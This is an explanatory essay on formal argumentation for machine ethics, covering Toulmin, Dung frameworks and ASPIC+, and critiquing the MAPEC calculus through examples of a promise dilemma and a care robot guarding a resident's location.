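# Ethical reasoning for artificial agents modelled as argumentation

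## Arguments, warrants and attacks

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents reasoning as building and comparing arguments for and against a claim. It grew out of attempts in the 1980s to model everyday reasoning from incomplete or contradictory information, and researchers have since applied it to law, medicine, negotiation between software agents and, less often, ethics. In ethics, the claim is usually about what an agent (a robot, a program or a person) ought to do, and it is accepted as long as the argument for it survives the objections. The moral proof-event calculus (MAPEC), which Almpani, Stefaneas and Frangos published in 2022, treats even the violation of a moral principle as a counterargument to that principle.

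The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* describes an argument either as a structure in which premises support a conclusion or as a speech act in which a person asserts premises and draws a conclusion. Logicians mostly work with the first sense. They take the arguments as given and work out which can be accepted together.

### Rules with exceptions

Anna promised Ben that she would come to his flat at six and help him move a sofa. People should keep their promises, so she concludes that she should be at Ben's at six. At half past five her neighbour knocks with a deep cut in his hand and asks for a lift to the hospital. She cannot do both. Most people would say that she should drive the neighbour, although nothing she believed earlier has turned out false. She did promise, and she still thinks that people should keep their promises. Then the neighbour's daughter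 offers to drive him instead, so Anna can again conclude that she should be at Ben's at six.

Classical deductive logic cannot reproduce this sequence because it is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. Almpani, Lisanyuk and Schumann (2022), in *Trends in Argumentation Logic*, write this as "if Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ", where Σ and Σ′ are sets of premises, φ is a conclusion, and ⊢ means "deductively entails". Reasoning is non-monotonic, or defeasible, when new information can require a conclusion to be withdrawn without showing any earlier premise to be false.

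Prakken (2025) works through a moral dispute with the same structure in *Computational Argumentation*. One speaker says that a newspaper may not report a politician's illness, because nobody may publish private information against a person's will. The other accepts that principle, but adds that the politician is a cabinet minister, that the disease might affect his work, and that newspapers may publish anything of public significance. The shared premises now support two conflicting arguments and give no reason to favour either, so the first conclusion is no longer justified. The first speaker restores it by arguing that the disease will probably not affect the minister's work, and that privacy takes priority in such a case. A strict deductive logician would say that the second speaker was wrong to resist the first argument's conclusion after accepting its premises.

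People seldom attach a complete list of exceptions to their rules, and for moral rules it is hard to see how such a list would end. Anna's rule about keeping promises would need exceptions for floods, sick children and Ben's own change of mind, and the exception for injured neighbours would need its own exception for neighbours with daughters. *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) describes a starving orphan who takes an apple from a supermarket. Some philosophers find the theft acceptable while still holding that stealing is wrong. Prakken allows that in some cases the exception is best read as part of the rule from the start. Anna may always have meant "keep your promises unless somebody is hurt", and the neighbour only brought this out.

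In *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, Prakken credits the philosopher John Pollock with arguably the first mature formal argumentation system, in 1987. Prakken traces Pollock's notion of a defeasible reason partly to W. D. Ross's "prima facie" moral rules (1930), which bind unless a weightier consideration opposes them.

### Toulmin's six parts

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin complained that logicians ignored how people argue outside mathematics. His alternative divides an argument into six parts. The claim, data and warrant form the core, and the other three show how well founded and how firm the argument is.

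| Part | What it does | In Anna's case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the arguer asserts | Anna should be at Ben's flat at six |
| Data | Gives the facts behind the claim | Yesterday she told Ben that she would come |
| Warrant | Licenses the step from data to claim | Someone who has promised to do a thing should do it |
| Backing | Gives grounds for the warrant itself | People plan around promises, and promising would be useless if nobody kept them |
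| Qualifier | Shows how firmly the claim holds | "Presumably" |
| Rebuttal | Names circumstances in which the warrant gives no licence | Unless somebody urgently needs help that only she can give |

The distinction between data and warrant matters most for what follows. If Ben doubts that Anna promised, she can point to the message she sent yesterday. But if he asks why that message should settle what she does today, more facts about it will not help, and she has to state the warrant, the rule that links her promise to what she should do.

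Toulmin also held that outside mathematics an argument is good if its proponent can defend it in a properly conducted dispute, whatever its logical form. Van Eemeren and Verheij, in *Argumentation Theory in Formal and Computational Perspective*, place his book at the start of modern argumentation theory, which from the 1970s developed largely in opposition to formal logic. According to Prakken, computer scientists took little notice of it until about 2000. Argumentation theorists rejected formal methods for decades because they equated them with deductive logic. This was a mistake, because defeasible logics can represent much of what Toulmin described, including his exceptions.

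### Three ways to attack an argument

Prakken has separate names for attacks on an argument's premises, on its conclusion and on the step between them.

Undermining an argument means denying one of its premises, for example by saying "Anna never promised, she said she might come." Rebutting it means arguing for a contrary conclusion, as when the neighbour's injury gives Anna a reason to be somewhere else at six. Undercutting it means denying that the premises support the conclusion in this case, without arguing for the opposite. Suppose Ben texts Anna, "Don't worry about tonight." She did promise, so the premise still holds, but her promise no longer shows that she must come. The text gives her no reason to stay away, and she may still turn up. In Pollock's own example, an object looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. Discovering that a red lamp is shining on it removes this reason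 without suggesting that the object is any other colour.

Undermining works against any argument with a doubtful premise. The other two attacks work only against defeasible steps, since a valid deduction with true premises cannot have a false conclusion.

Writers use "rebuttal" and "undercut" in different senses. Toulmin's "rebuttal" is an exception to a warrant, so it is closer to an undercut than to a rebutting attack. Since 1993, one school of logicians has used "undercut" for attacks on premises, and Prakken says the resulting confusion persists.

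Perhaps every undercut is really an undermining. If we add the premise "circumstances are normal" to Anna's argument and make the step to the conclusion deductive, Ben's text shows that premise to be false. Assumption-based argumentation, a rival family of systems, works this way and needs only one kind of attack, but the modeller has to turn every conflict into an attack on an explicit assumption. Prakken thinks the result strays further from how people actually argue, though he is not a neutral judge because he helped design the main rule-based alternative.

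### Dung's framework

Knowing who attacks whom does not yet settle what Anna should do, because an attacker may itself fall to a third argument. The standard treatment comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, and its central move is to ignore everything inside the arguments. An argumentation framework is a pair AF = (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks ⊆ AR × AR is a relation between them. One can draw it as dots joined by arrows. Dung then defines which sets of dots a reasoner can accept together:

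- A set S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a preferred extension if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.
- S is a stable extension if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it.
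- The grounded extension is the least fixed point of the function F, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. In a finite framework one finds it by applying F to the empty set, then to the result, and so on until nothing changes.

There are three arguments about Anna's evening. Argument a is that she should go to Ben's because she promised. Argument b is that she should drive the neighbour to hospital because he has a deep cut, so she cannot go to Ben's. Argument c is that the daughter is taking him, so his injury gives Anna no reason to drive. If Anna ranks an injury above a sofa, b attacks a but a does not attack b. Argument c attacks b by undercutting it, so the framework is a chain of attacks from c to b to a.

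Nothing attacks c, so even the empty set defends it, and F(∅) = {c}. Since c attacks b, the set {c} also defends a, which gives F({c}) = {a, c}. Applying F again adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {a, c}, and Anna should go to Ben's. Logicians call this reinstatement, because c makes a acceptable again by defeating b, the only attacker of a. The set {a} is conflict-free but not admissible, because a does not attack b.

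In a second version of the story, there is no daughter, and the neighbour is unhurt but wants a lift to an appointment he will otherwise miss. Anna has no view on whether the appointment matters more than the sofa. Then a and b attack each other, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. But {a} and {b} are both admissible, because each argument attacks its attacker.

| | c attacks b, b attacks a | a and b attack each other |
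|---|---|---|
| Conflict-free sets | ∅, {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, c} | ∅, {a}, {b} |
| Admissible sets | ∅, {c}, {a, c} | ∅, {a}, {b} |
| Grounded extension | {a, c} | ∅ |
| Preferred extensions | {a, c} | {a} and {b} |
| Stable extensions | {a, c} | {a} and {b} |

The agreement in the chain follows from a theorem Dung proved. If a framework contains no infinite sequence of arguments in which each attacks the one before, it has exactly one complete extension (an admissible set containing every argument it defends), and this extension is also grounded, preferred and stable. Two arguments that attack each other break the condition, since alternating between them produces an infinite sequence.

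A game that resembles a real dispute gives the same verdicts as the grounded extension. In Prakken's description, a proponent puts forward an argument, and the players then take turns attacking the previous move. The proponent may not repeat an argument and must choose attackers that the opponent's last argument does not attack in return. Whoever moves last wins. In the chain, the proponent plays a, the opponent plays b, and the proponent plays c. The opponent has no reply, so the proponent wins. In the pair, the proponent plays a and the opponent plays b. The proponent's only possible reply is to repeat a, which the rules forbid, so the opponent wins.

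The pair is a small moral dilemma in Boissier and colleagues' sense: a choice between two options, each with ethical reasons behind it, where the agent cannot carry out both. Anna gets no instruction under grounded semantics and two under preferred semantics. A cautious ("sceptical") reasoner, who accepts only what appears in every preferred extension, also gets none. The logic is not at fault, since Anna has no reason to prefer one option, but a robot still has to do something at six o'clock, and Dung's definitions don't determine which option it should choose.

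Under stable semantics, a framework may have no extension at all. If three arguments attack one another in a ring, no stable extension exists and the only preferred extension is empty. Dung argues that this does not necessarily mean the model is wrong. His example is a love triangle in which each person prefers someone who prefers the third. No stable set of marriages exists among the three, and any fault lies in the situation.

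### Building arguments from rules

Dung's framework takes the attacks between arguments as given. To explain why b attacks a and not the reverse, one must look inside the arguments, and ASPIC+ is a widely used method for doing so. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, a tutorial by Modgil and Prakken, sets out what the user must supply: a logical language, two kinds of rules, premises (some certain, some open to attack) and an ordering of arguments by strength. Strict rules, written →, guarantee their conclusions, while defeasible rules, written ⇒, only create a presumption. Each defeasible rule has a name in the language, so an argument can conclude that the rule does not apply.

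An argument is then either a single premise or the result of applying a rule to the conclusions of smaller arguments. For Anna, let d1 be the rule promised ⇒ meet, and d2 the rule hurt ⇒ drive. She cannot be in two places, which gives the strict rules drive → ¬meet and meet → ¬drive. Her arguments come out as follows:

- A: promised ⇒ meet → ¬drive
- B: hurt ⇒ drive → ¬meet
- C: daughter is driving ⇒ ¬d2

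A and B rebut each other, each at the other's defeasible step, and C undercuts B. Which attacks succeed depends on the strength ordering, and a successful attack is a defeat in ASPIC+ terms. A rebutting or undermining attack fails if its target is strictly stronger than the attacker. An undercut succeeds whatever the ordering. If d2 ranks above d1, then B defeats A, A does not defeat B, and C defeats B, so the defeats form the same chain as before, from C to B to A. The defeats become the arrows of a Dung framework, and the definitions above then determine which arguments are accepted.

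The two strict rules express one fact in two directions, but both are needed. Without meet → ¬drive, A cannot attack B, because ASPIC+ forbids rebutting a conclusion that comes from a strict rule. If Anna then ranks the promise above the injury, B's attack on A fails too, and the system accepts both "meet" and "not meet". For this reason, *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* recommends that users include the contrapositive of every strict rule.

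There is less agreement on how to rank whole arguments. The "last link" principle ranks them by their last defeasible rules, while the "weakest link" principle takes every uncertain premise and rule into account. The tutorial's test case is a professor who snores in a university library, with three rules: snoring is misbehaviour, misbehaviour is a ground for denying access, and professors may not be denied access. If the rule denying access for misbehaviour outranks the rule protecting professors, and the rule that snoring is misbehaviour is the weakest, the professor loses access under the last link principle but keeps it under the weakest link principle. Some writers favour the last link for legal and moral rules, and the weakest link for chains of empirical evidence. Anna's reasoning involves both moral rules and empirical evidence. If she doubts whether the cut is deep, her doubt does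 not affect the last link ranking of B against A, which depends only on the rules d1 and d2.

The user supplies the ordering. ASPIC+ accepts either "injuries outrank promises" or "promises outrank injuries", so its moral content comes entirely from the user.

### Support

Attack is the only relation between arguments in Dung's framework. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, points out that it is often more natural to support an argument than to attack its attacker. Several researchers have therefore added a support relation, and they call the result a bipolar framework. However, support can mean different things. Singh (2025), in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, lists three parts of an argument that a supporter might reinforce (the claim, a premise or the warrant) and notes that researchers do not use the terms uniformly and mostly do not follow Toulmin.

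Let s be the argument that Ben has taken the afternoon off for the move, and let s support a. On the "deductive" reading, anyone who accepts s must accept a. When the neighbour's cut hand defeats a, Anna must therefore also reject s and stop believing that Ben took the afternoon off, even though the injury has no bearing on whether he did. On the "necessary" reading, anyone who accepts a must accept s. Then a fails if Ben was in fact at work, although the promise never depended on his day off. This reading suits cases where s is a premise of a, such as the fact that Anna spoke to Ben at all. A third reading, "evidential" support, counts an argument only if a chain of support links it to evidence.

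None of these captures how s seems to add weight to a and make it harder to defeat. Representing that requires degrees of strength, so some later systems attach numerical weights to arguments.

Prakken objects that it is often unclear what an abstract support relation models. He checked several proposals against ASPIC+, where smaller arguments support the larger arguments that contain them. Evidential support matched this structure under preferred semantics, and a version of necessary support matched it under all four of Dung's semantics. A framework that other researchers had proposed for deductive support turned out to be unrelated to argumentation based on classical logic. Prakken proposes that any paper that extends Dung's framework should also present at least one non-trivial system of concrete arguments that the extension describes, though he expects some colleagues to disagree.

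## Moral claims as arguments, violations as counterarguments

MAPEC has both support and attack relations, so Prakken's demand for concrete arguments applies to it. Almpani, Stefaneas and Frangos (2022), in *Argumentation-Based Logic for Ethical Decision Making*, treat a moral principle as the claim of an argument and write that "the violations are analogous to the counterarguments". Toulmin's scheme suits moral principles well, but the analogy for violations is harder to defend because people often break rules they accept.

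### From proofs to principles

The calculus began as a model of how mathematicians find proofs. The computer scientist Joseph Goguen coined the term "proof-event" for a proof considered as a social event, which happens at a particular time and place and may turn out to be incomplete or wrong. A prover offers the proof and an interpreter checks it. Almpani (2022), in *Argumentation and Rule-based Logic in Mathematical Proving and Legal-AI applications*, describes such events as exchanges of arguments, and the result is APEC, the argumentation-based proof-event calculus. An argument in APEC has the form

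e = ⟨communicate⟨Φ, c⟩, w⟩

where Φ is the data, c the claim and w the warrant, which in mathematics means the rules of inference. "Communicate" records that somebody has put the argument to others. Almpani sets three conditions:

- Φ ⊬ ⊥, so the data do not contradict one another.
- Φ ⊢ c, so the claim follows from the data.
- No smaller set Φ′ ⊂ Φ gives Φ′ ⊢ c, so the argument contains no idle data.

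Her example is Pythagoras's theorem. The data are a right-angled triangle, the claim is that the squares on the two shorter sides add up to the square on the longest, and the warrant is Euclid's proof. One collection contains 370 proofs of the theorem, so the same data and claim can go with many warrants.

Definition 1 of the MAPEC paper carries this structure over to ethics.

| Symbol | Meaning |
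|---|---|
| e | An "abstract ethical event", which is an argument whose purpose is to defend an ethical principle |
| Φ | The data |
| w | The warrant, which comes from ethical reasoning and a system of norms |
| c | The ethical claim, meaning the principle that e defends |
| E | The set of ethical events for c, since one principle may have several arguments behind it |
| e* | The violation event, in the position of a counterargument |

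An ethical argument is in force when it concludes c from Φ by way of w. Almpani and colleagues add that c can also be read as "the supporter considers it immoral to permit or cause ¬c (to happen)". They do not say what the violation event e* consists of, but a counterargument in APEC has its own data and claim, written e*⟨Ψ, β⟩, so the violation event presumably has them too.

Definition 3 turns these arguments into actions:

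support(e, t) ⇒ᵃ c

attack(e*, t) ⇒ᵃ ¬c

The first formula means that in context a at time t, a supporter defends the principle c with the argument e. The second means that in context a at time t, a violator contravenes c with the violation e*. The context is the set of circumstances in which the agents act, such as a hospital visit or a day at work, and APEC's temporal predicates use t to determine which arguments still stand. Definition 3 describes both formulas in words but gives no rule for deriving c or ¬c from them. If a support and an attack occur in the same context, one arrow points to c and the other to ¬c, and the choice between them has to come from outside the definition.

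In her thesis, Almpani writes support(e′, t) instead of support(e, t), where e′ is a further event that backs e. In the paper, an agent supports c by putting forward e itself, whereas in the thesis the agent strengthens an argument that somebody has already put forward. APEC recognises two ways to do this. The agent can offer an equivalent argument, with the same data and claim but perhaps another warrant, or elaborate the original by adding steps that help it reach its claim. This account of support is at least more definite than the support arrows in most bipolar frameworks.

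### Supporters and violators

In MAPEC, Almpani and colleagues cast the ethically correct agent as the supporter and the violator as the attacker. In mathematics, the attacker is usually a helpful colleague. Almpani also models an online project in which volunteers worked on an Olympiad problem about a guessing game. One counterargument there refutes the idea that player A can always win, because player B might simply guess right. Raising this objection violates no rule and brings the group closer to a solution. Under MAPEC, however, a member of an ethics committee who argues in good faith that a rule is too strict would have to take the violator's role, since the calculus has no other place for a critic.

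The moral side of the calculus comes from research on what a social robot needs in order to behave acceptably among people. According to that research, a robot needs norms and also a vocabulary for talking about them. Almpani and colleagues list three parts of the vocabulary:

- a normative frame, with words for the features of norms and for the qualities of agents;
- a language of violation, with words for what someone did and what sort of violator they are;
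- a language of responses to violation.

A robot uses this vocabulary to recognise, clarify or defend norms, and to intervene or put things right after somebody has broken one. The research on moral competence also covers a robot's own violations, which the robot may justify or apologise for, or after which it may say that it intends to do better. Only a robot that justifies its act disputes that the act was wrong. A robot that apologises concedes that it broke a norm that applied. MAPEC describes responses to violations as arguments and counterarguments, but it is not obvious how an apology could be either.

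### A care robot and a resident's location

Ruth is eighty-one and lives in a care home, where a robot brings the meals and finds residents by the wristbands they wear. Her nephew Daniel telephones and asks the robot where she is. Ruth has never agreed that he may know. The robot's argument for saying nothing, e, has these parts:

- **Data Φ:** The robot knows where Ruth is. Ruth has not agreed to let Daniel know.
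- **Warrant w:** A robot that knows where a resident is should not tell anyone unless the resident has agreed.
- **Claim c:** The robot should not tell Daniel where Ruth is.

The data are consistent, and both are necessary for the warrant to apply. "Ruth is in the garden" would be unnecessary, even if true. The condition Φ ⊢ c holds only if we count w among the rules of inference, because ordinary logic does not derive a "should not" from a lack of consent. Almpani intends this reading, in which a warrant links data to a claim as an inference rule links premises to a conclusion.

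At three o'clock the robot tells Daniel that it cannot give out Ruth's location without her agreement. In the notation of Definition 3, this is support(e, t) ⇒ᵃ c, where t is three o'clock and a is a telephone call from outside the home. A robot with a broken loudspeaker would also have kept Ruth's location private, but it would not have supported anything because it had no argument. Almpani and colleagues say they want to show that an agent acts for the right reasons, and not only that it does the right thing. A structure with data and a warrant can record this difference.

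The structure also shows where ethics differs from geometry. Suppose a programmer keeps Ruth's data and claim but changes the warrant to "A robot should not do things that make residents take off their wristbands, and telling people where they are without their agreement does." APEC classes the two arguments as equivalent. This is harmless for Pythagoras's theorem, since a second proof can only add confidence. But if the home fits wristbands that residents cannot remove, only the old warrant still gives the robot a reason to keep quiet. Moral arguments that support the same response to Daniel's call can support different responses to the next one, so a modeller should not treat them as interchangeable.

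Each of the three kinds of attack can now meet the argument about Ruth.

A nurse undermines the argument by telling the robot that Ruth signed a form this morning allowing Daniel to know where she is. If the nurse is right, one of the data is false, so the argument no longer provides a reason not to tell him, though there might still be another.

Somebody might undercut the argument by pointing out that Daniel is calling from the garden gate and can see Ruth on her bench. She has not agreed, so the data are still true. But the warrant is meant to stop people from finding out where residents are, and an answer would tell Daniel nothing new. The fact that Daniel can see her does not give the robot a reason to answer him either, and it may still decline.

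A rebuttal argues for the opposite conclusion. In this example, Ruth has fallen and lies unconscious in the garden, the staff are all on the top floor, and Daniel is outside the building. The data Ψ of the counterargument e*⟨Ψ, β⟩ are that Ruth needs help at once and that Daniel is the nearest person who can give it. Its warrant is that a robot should get help to an injured resident as fast as it can. Its claim β is that the robot should tell Daniel where she is, which is incompatible with c. Ruth still hasn't consented, and the privacy rule still applies. Somebody has to decide that her safety matters more, and MAPEC handles such decisions by ranking principles.

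Almpani's formulas for these attacks contain some slips that need correcting before they are programmed. In her English text, undermining attacks premises and undercutting attacks inference rules, as is usual, but the formal conditions beneath the two definitions appear to be swapped, and the Greek summary of the thesis also has the labels the other way round. Her clause for rebutting gives the counterargument the same data Φ as its target. Since Φ is consistent and entails c, it cannot also entail ¬c, so taken literally the clause allows no rebuttals. Her general definition of a counterargument uses separate data Ψ, which must be what she intends.

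Almpani defines ⊢ as deductive inference, yet she describes the steps that a counterargument attacks as defeasible. Since an undercut cannot apply to a valid deduction, a modeller who wants to represent Daniel at the garden gate must either make w a defeasible rule or add "Daniel does not already know" to the data. The second option turns the undercut into an undermining.

### Breaking a rule without disputing it

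None of these three cases is a plain violation. Suppose instead that Ruth is well and has not agreed to anything, and that Daniel cannot see her. The night porter takes his call. The porter knows the rule and thinks it is a good one, but he wants to get back to his film, so he looks at the robot's screen and tells Daniel that Ruth is in the garden room.

MAPEC records this as attack(e*, t) ⇒ᵃ ¬c, but there is no argument to put in e*. The porter does not dispute the data or the warrant, and he can offer no facts from which it would follow that Daniel should know. If the manager asked him whether he ought to have told Daniel, he would say no and give the argument e as his reason. His action is not evidence that the rule is mistaken, just as shoplifting is not evidence that shops should give their goods away. A software fault that made the robot read out Ruth's location would give even less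 reason to doubt the rule.

The opposite case, a counterargument without a violation, is just as common. The manager thinks the privacy rule is too strict for close relatives. She sends the trustees a counterargument, with data and a warrant, but refuses to tell relatives anything until the trustees answer.

Two points support the analogy. First, a deed can carry a message. By his behaviour, the porter shows Ruth that her wishes count for less than his film, which helps to explain why she might be angry even if Daniel's knowing does her no harm. Second, the formula for e contains the word "communicate". But a message of this kind gives nobody a reason to believe it, and the software fault carries no message.

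The other point in its favour is that some norms depend on what people do. Almpani and colleagues describe a system of norms as containing "a society's principles for ethical behavior". If the staff of every care home gave out residents' locations every day, and nobody minded, an observer could reasonably doubt that the society still had a norm against it. Widespread violation would count against a premise about which norms exist, although one porter's phone call does not. Even widespread violation would not settle whether residents ought to have their privacy.

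### Duties that survive their violation

On the morning after the porter's call, the home ought to tell Ruth what happened, a duty it would not have had if the porter had kept quiet. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, calls this a contrary-to-duty obligation, which van der Torre and Tan define as one that is in force only if another obligation has been violated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives the everyday examples that someone who has hurt a friend should apologise and that a borrower who returns library books late must pay a fine.

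If O p means that p ought to be the case, an unfulfilled obligation is simply O p together with ¬p, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* puts it. The obligation and the failure sit side by side without contradiction. Let p be "Ruth's location stays private" and n be "the home notifies Ruth of a disclosure". Four statements then describe the situation:

1. O p: her location ought to stay private.
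2. O(p → ¬n): it ought to be that if her location stays private, the home does not notify her of a disclosure.
3. ¬p → O n: if her location does not stay private, the home ought to notify her.
4. ¬p: her location did not stay private.

Statements 1 and 2 together imply that the home ought not to notify Ruth (O¬n), and statements 3 and 4 imply that it ought to (O n). Standard deontic logic has an axiom that rules out such conflicts, so the four statements are inconsistent in it, although they describe an ordinary morning in a care home. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised this puzzle in 1963, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the formalisation, the logic or our intuitions must be at fault.

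MAPEC's treatment of violation would remove the contradiction, but it would also remove the duty that the porter broke. If the porter's call defeats the argument for c, statement 1 is dropped, O¬n no longer follows, and only the duty to notify Ruth remains. The home would still send Ruth a notification, but it could not tell her that anyone had wronged her, because its reasoning would treat the case like the one in which she signed the form.

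Under Definition 1 in the paper, an ethical argument is in force when it reaches c. In her thesis, Almpani instead writes that the ethical principle is in force under that condition, and adds that the temporal predicates finally mark the principle as valid or terminated. Since an unanswered counterargument terminates what it attacks, an unanswered violation would then terminate the principle. A care home could not run this way, because the porter's successor would be free to tell any caller anything the next evening.

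In each row below, Daniel learns from the robot or a member of staff where Ruth is. The cases differ in what the home owes her afterwards.

| Circumstances | Effect on the argument for privacy | What the home owes Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| She signed a consent form | Undermined, because one of the data is false | Nothing |
| Daniel can already see her | Undercut, because the rule has no application | Nothing |
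| She is unconscious and he is nearest | Rebutted, if her safety ranks higher | An account of what happened and why |
| The porter wants to get back to his film | None | An admission, an apology and better control of the screen |

A model that classes all four as successful attacks on c loses the information that the right-hand column depends on.

### Two meanings of c

The analogy may have seemed natural because c has two meanings in Definition 1. As an ethical principle, c is something like "Ruth's location should stay private." But Almpani and colleagues also write that a supporter thinks it immoral to permit ¬c "to happen". Since principles don't happen, c must here be a state of affairs, such as "Ruth's location is private."

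Support makes sense only if c is the principle that Ruth's location should stay private. A moral warrant can take us from the fact that she has not agreed to the conclusion that her location should stay private, but not to the conclusion that it is private, because her lack of consent does not by itself prevent disclosure. Attack, when it means violation, makes sense only if c is the state of affairs in which her location is private. Once the porter has told Daniel, her location is no longer private, so ¬c is true, but the principle that it should have stayed private may still hold. Each formula in Definition 3 is reasonable on its own, but they are reasonable together only if c changes its meaning between the two lines.

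### Two repairs

One repair is to let c stand for the state of affairs throughout and write the principle separately as O c, which becomes the conclusion of argument e. Supporting c then means keeping it true, for example by declining to answer Daniel or locking the screen, and attacking c means making it false. This fits the wording of Definition 3, where supporters "defend" and violators "contravene". It also covers the software fault, which can make c false without having any reasons. The obligation O c correctly stays in force after the porter's call.

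However, an attack in this sense is no longer an attack in Dung's sense, because a further argument cannot reinstate what was attacked. The daughter's offer to drive reinstated the argument from Anna's promise, but no argument will make Daniel forget where Ruth is. Whether her location is private depends on who knows it, which we learn by checking what happened. The calculus would need a record of events alongside its arguments, and extensions would apply only to the arguments.

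The other repair keeps e* as an argument but narrows what counts as an argument. A violator who attacks c claims that the principle does not bind in this context, or that something outweighs it. The small a over the arrow in Definition 3 suits this well, because the violator claims only that c fails in context a, not elsewhere. The robot that sends Daniel to the garden to help his unconscious aunt has such an argument. Value-based systems, which compare arguments by the values they promote, can treat the robot's disclosure as a justified violation.

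Almpani's own application tends to support this reading. Her thesis gives a fictional example of a wearable robot that holds its user's medical data. Under the general rule, the robot needs the user's consent before sharing the data, except in emergencies when the user cannot give it. After recovering, the user must be able to withdraw any consent that others gave on his behalf. Almpani lists "Share personal data without consent" as e₃, an ethical event that ranks below the other two, rather than as a violation event e*, even though it seems to be a clear violation of the rule.

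The exception reading fails as a general account of violation because the porter claims no exception. One could invent an argument for him ("the rule does not bind people who are watching a film"), but he does not believe it, so a robot would waste its time answering it. He needs a reprimand, or perhaps a screen he cannot read.

The two repairs work better together. The arguments, including claimed exceptions, then determine whether O c holds in context a, and the record of events determines whether c is true. A violation is a case in which O c holds and c is false. This reverses the relation that MAPEC proposes. If the form that Ruth signed defeats the argument for her privacy, telling Daniel is not a violation. The porter's call is a violation because every counterargument to O c has failed or nobody has made one. Combining the repairs also lets the manager argue against O c while keeping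 c true.

The robot needs sensors and logs to tell whether a disclosure has occurred, so it cannot reason ethically with arguments alone.

### What the 2022 paper contains

*Argumentation-Based Logic for Ethical Decision Making* is seven pages long, including the references. It contains four definitions: two specify the arguments and acts, as ethical events and ethical actions, and two rank rules and scenarios by how bad it is to violate them. It also outlines a procedure for people planning an AI project, in which they identify the agents and the normative frame, define the ethical events and rules, and then order the rules. The paper does not include any theorems, program or experiment.

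Almpani and colleagues nevertheless propose MAPEC as a way "to guarantee that AI agents only execute events that can be proved ethically acceptable". Such a guarantee needs a proof procedure, which Definition 3 does not supply because it does not specify what follows from a support or an attack. They leave it to future research to develop algorithms that would let a machine make decisions in this way and prove them with arguments. The prototype in Almpani's thesis goes somewhat further, with rules that a computer can run for the wearable robot, but its scenarios are invented.

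## When support and attack happen

Both formulas in MAPEC's Definition 3 include a time t, because an argument that holds at one time may not hold later. Almpani and colleagues do not define what follows from these times, and refer to APEC instead. APEC's temporal predicates combine Goguen's proof-events with the event calculus, a method from computer science.

### Proof-events and the event calculus

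Goguen described proof-events in a 2001 paper but did not develop the idea further. In *J. Goguen's Concept of Proof Events*, Vandoulakis recalls that the paper was forgotten until he and Petros Stefaneas revived it in 2014. The idea suits historians because, as *Proof-events in History of Mathematics* points out, proofs in old sources contain many informal parts that a reader has to understand and check, and that are often hard to formalise completely.

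Stefaneas and Vandoulakis (2015) gave proof-events a formal notation in *On Mathematical Proving*. Pitsiladis (2025), in *Theory of Institutions for semiotic–argumentational treatment of mathematical proof*, lists its components as a prover, an interpreter, an idea put into words, the problem it addresses, a time t, and a conviction value for how strongly someone believes the result. APEC replaces the idea with an argument made of data, warrant and claim. It has no conviction value, and t appears in the predicates rather than in the argument.

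Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot devised the event calculus in the 1980s so that a program could work out what is true at a given time from a record of events. They use "fluent" for a property that can be true at some times and false at others. *Planning with Individuals and Relations*, a textbook chapter, gives the two central rules, where R is a property and E and E₁ are events:

holds(R, T) ← event(E, T₀) ∧ T₀ < T ∧ initiates(E, R, T₀) ∧ ∼clipped(R, T₀, T)

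clipped(R, T₀, T) ← event(E₁, T₁) ∧ terminates(E₁, R, T₁) ∧ T₀ < T₁ ∧ T₁ < T

A property holds at time T if an earlier event started it and no event in between ended it. The sign ∼ stands for negation as failure, so the program treats "clipped" as false whenever it cannot derive it. Properties therefore last by default, and adding an event can make the program withdraw a conclusion.

Suppose that Ruth's location becomes private when she moves into the care home, and that at nine one evening the night porter calls Daniel and tells him where she is. The call terminates the property "Ruth's location is private", so the property no longer holds at one minute past nine. MAPEC needs this record of events to distinguish a violation from a counterargument. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) uses a simplified event calculus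 for a similar purpose, representing situations so that a program can reason about who is responsible for what.

APEC also uses "initiates" and "terminates", but to describe the progress of a debate rather than the state of the world, because its fluents are sequences of proof-events about one problem. A reply can revive a fluent after an attack.

### APEC's predicates and levels

The table gives the meaning of each predicate according to the English explanations, where e is an argument and f is the fluent it belongs to.

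| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Happens(e, t) | Somebody puts forward e at time t |
| Initiates(e, f, t) | At t, e opens f, with adequate support and no counterargument against it |
| ActiveAt(e, f, t) | By t, a later reply has defeated every counterargument |
| Clipped(e, f, t) | A counterargument has interrupted f and nobody has answered it by t |
| Terminates(e, f, t) | A counterargument made at t ends f, because no later argument answers it |
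| Valid(e, t) | The fluent is active and no counterargument has terminated it |

Two attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem illustrate the difference between clipping and terminating a fluent. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, but it had a gap, which clipped the fluent until he repaired the proof in 1994. In his 1847 attempt, Gabriel Lamé assumed that certain complex numbers factor into primes in only one way. Joseph Liouville pointed out the mistake at once, Lamé never repaired it, and the fluent terminated. When somebody found the gap in Wiles's proof, nobody could have known whether it had clipped the fluent or terminated it.

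APEC also sorts arguments into three levels, following the computer scientist Antonis Kakas and his colleagues. Object-level arguments concern the problem itself and may support conflicting claims. First-level priority arguments settle these conflicts by ranking one object-level argument above another. Higher-order priority arguments settle conflicts between priority arguments. In the care home, "the robot should keep Ruth's location private" and "the robot should get help to her" are claims of object-level arguments. "An injured resident's safety outranks her privacy" is a first-level priority argument. A trustee who adds that this ranking applies only when no member of staff can reach the resident is making a higher-order priority argument.

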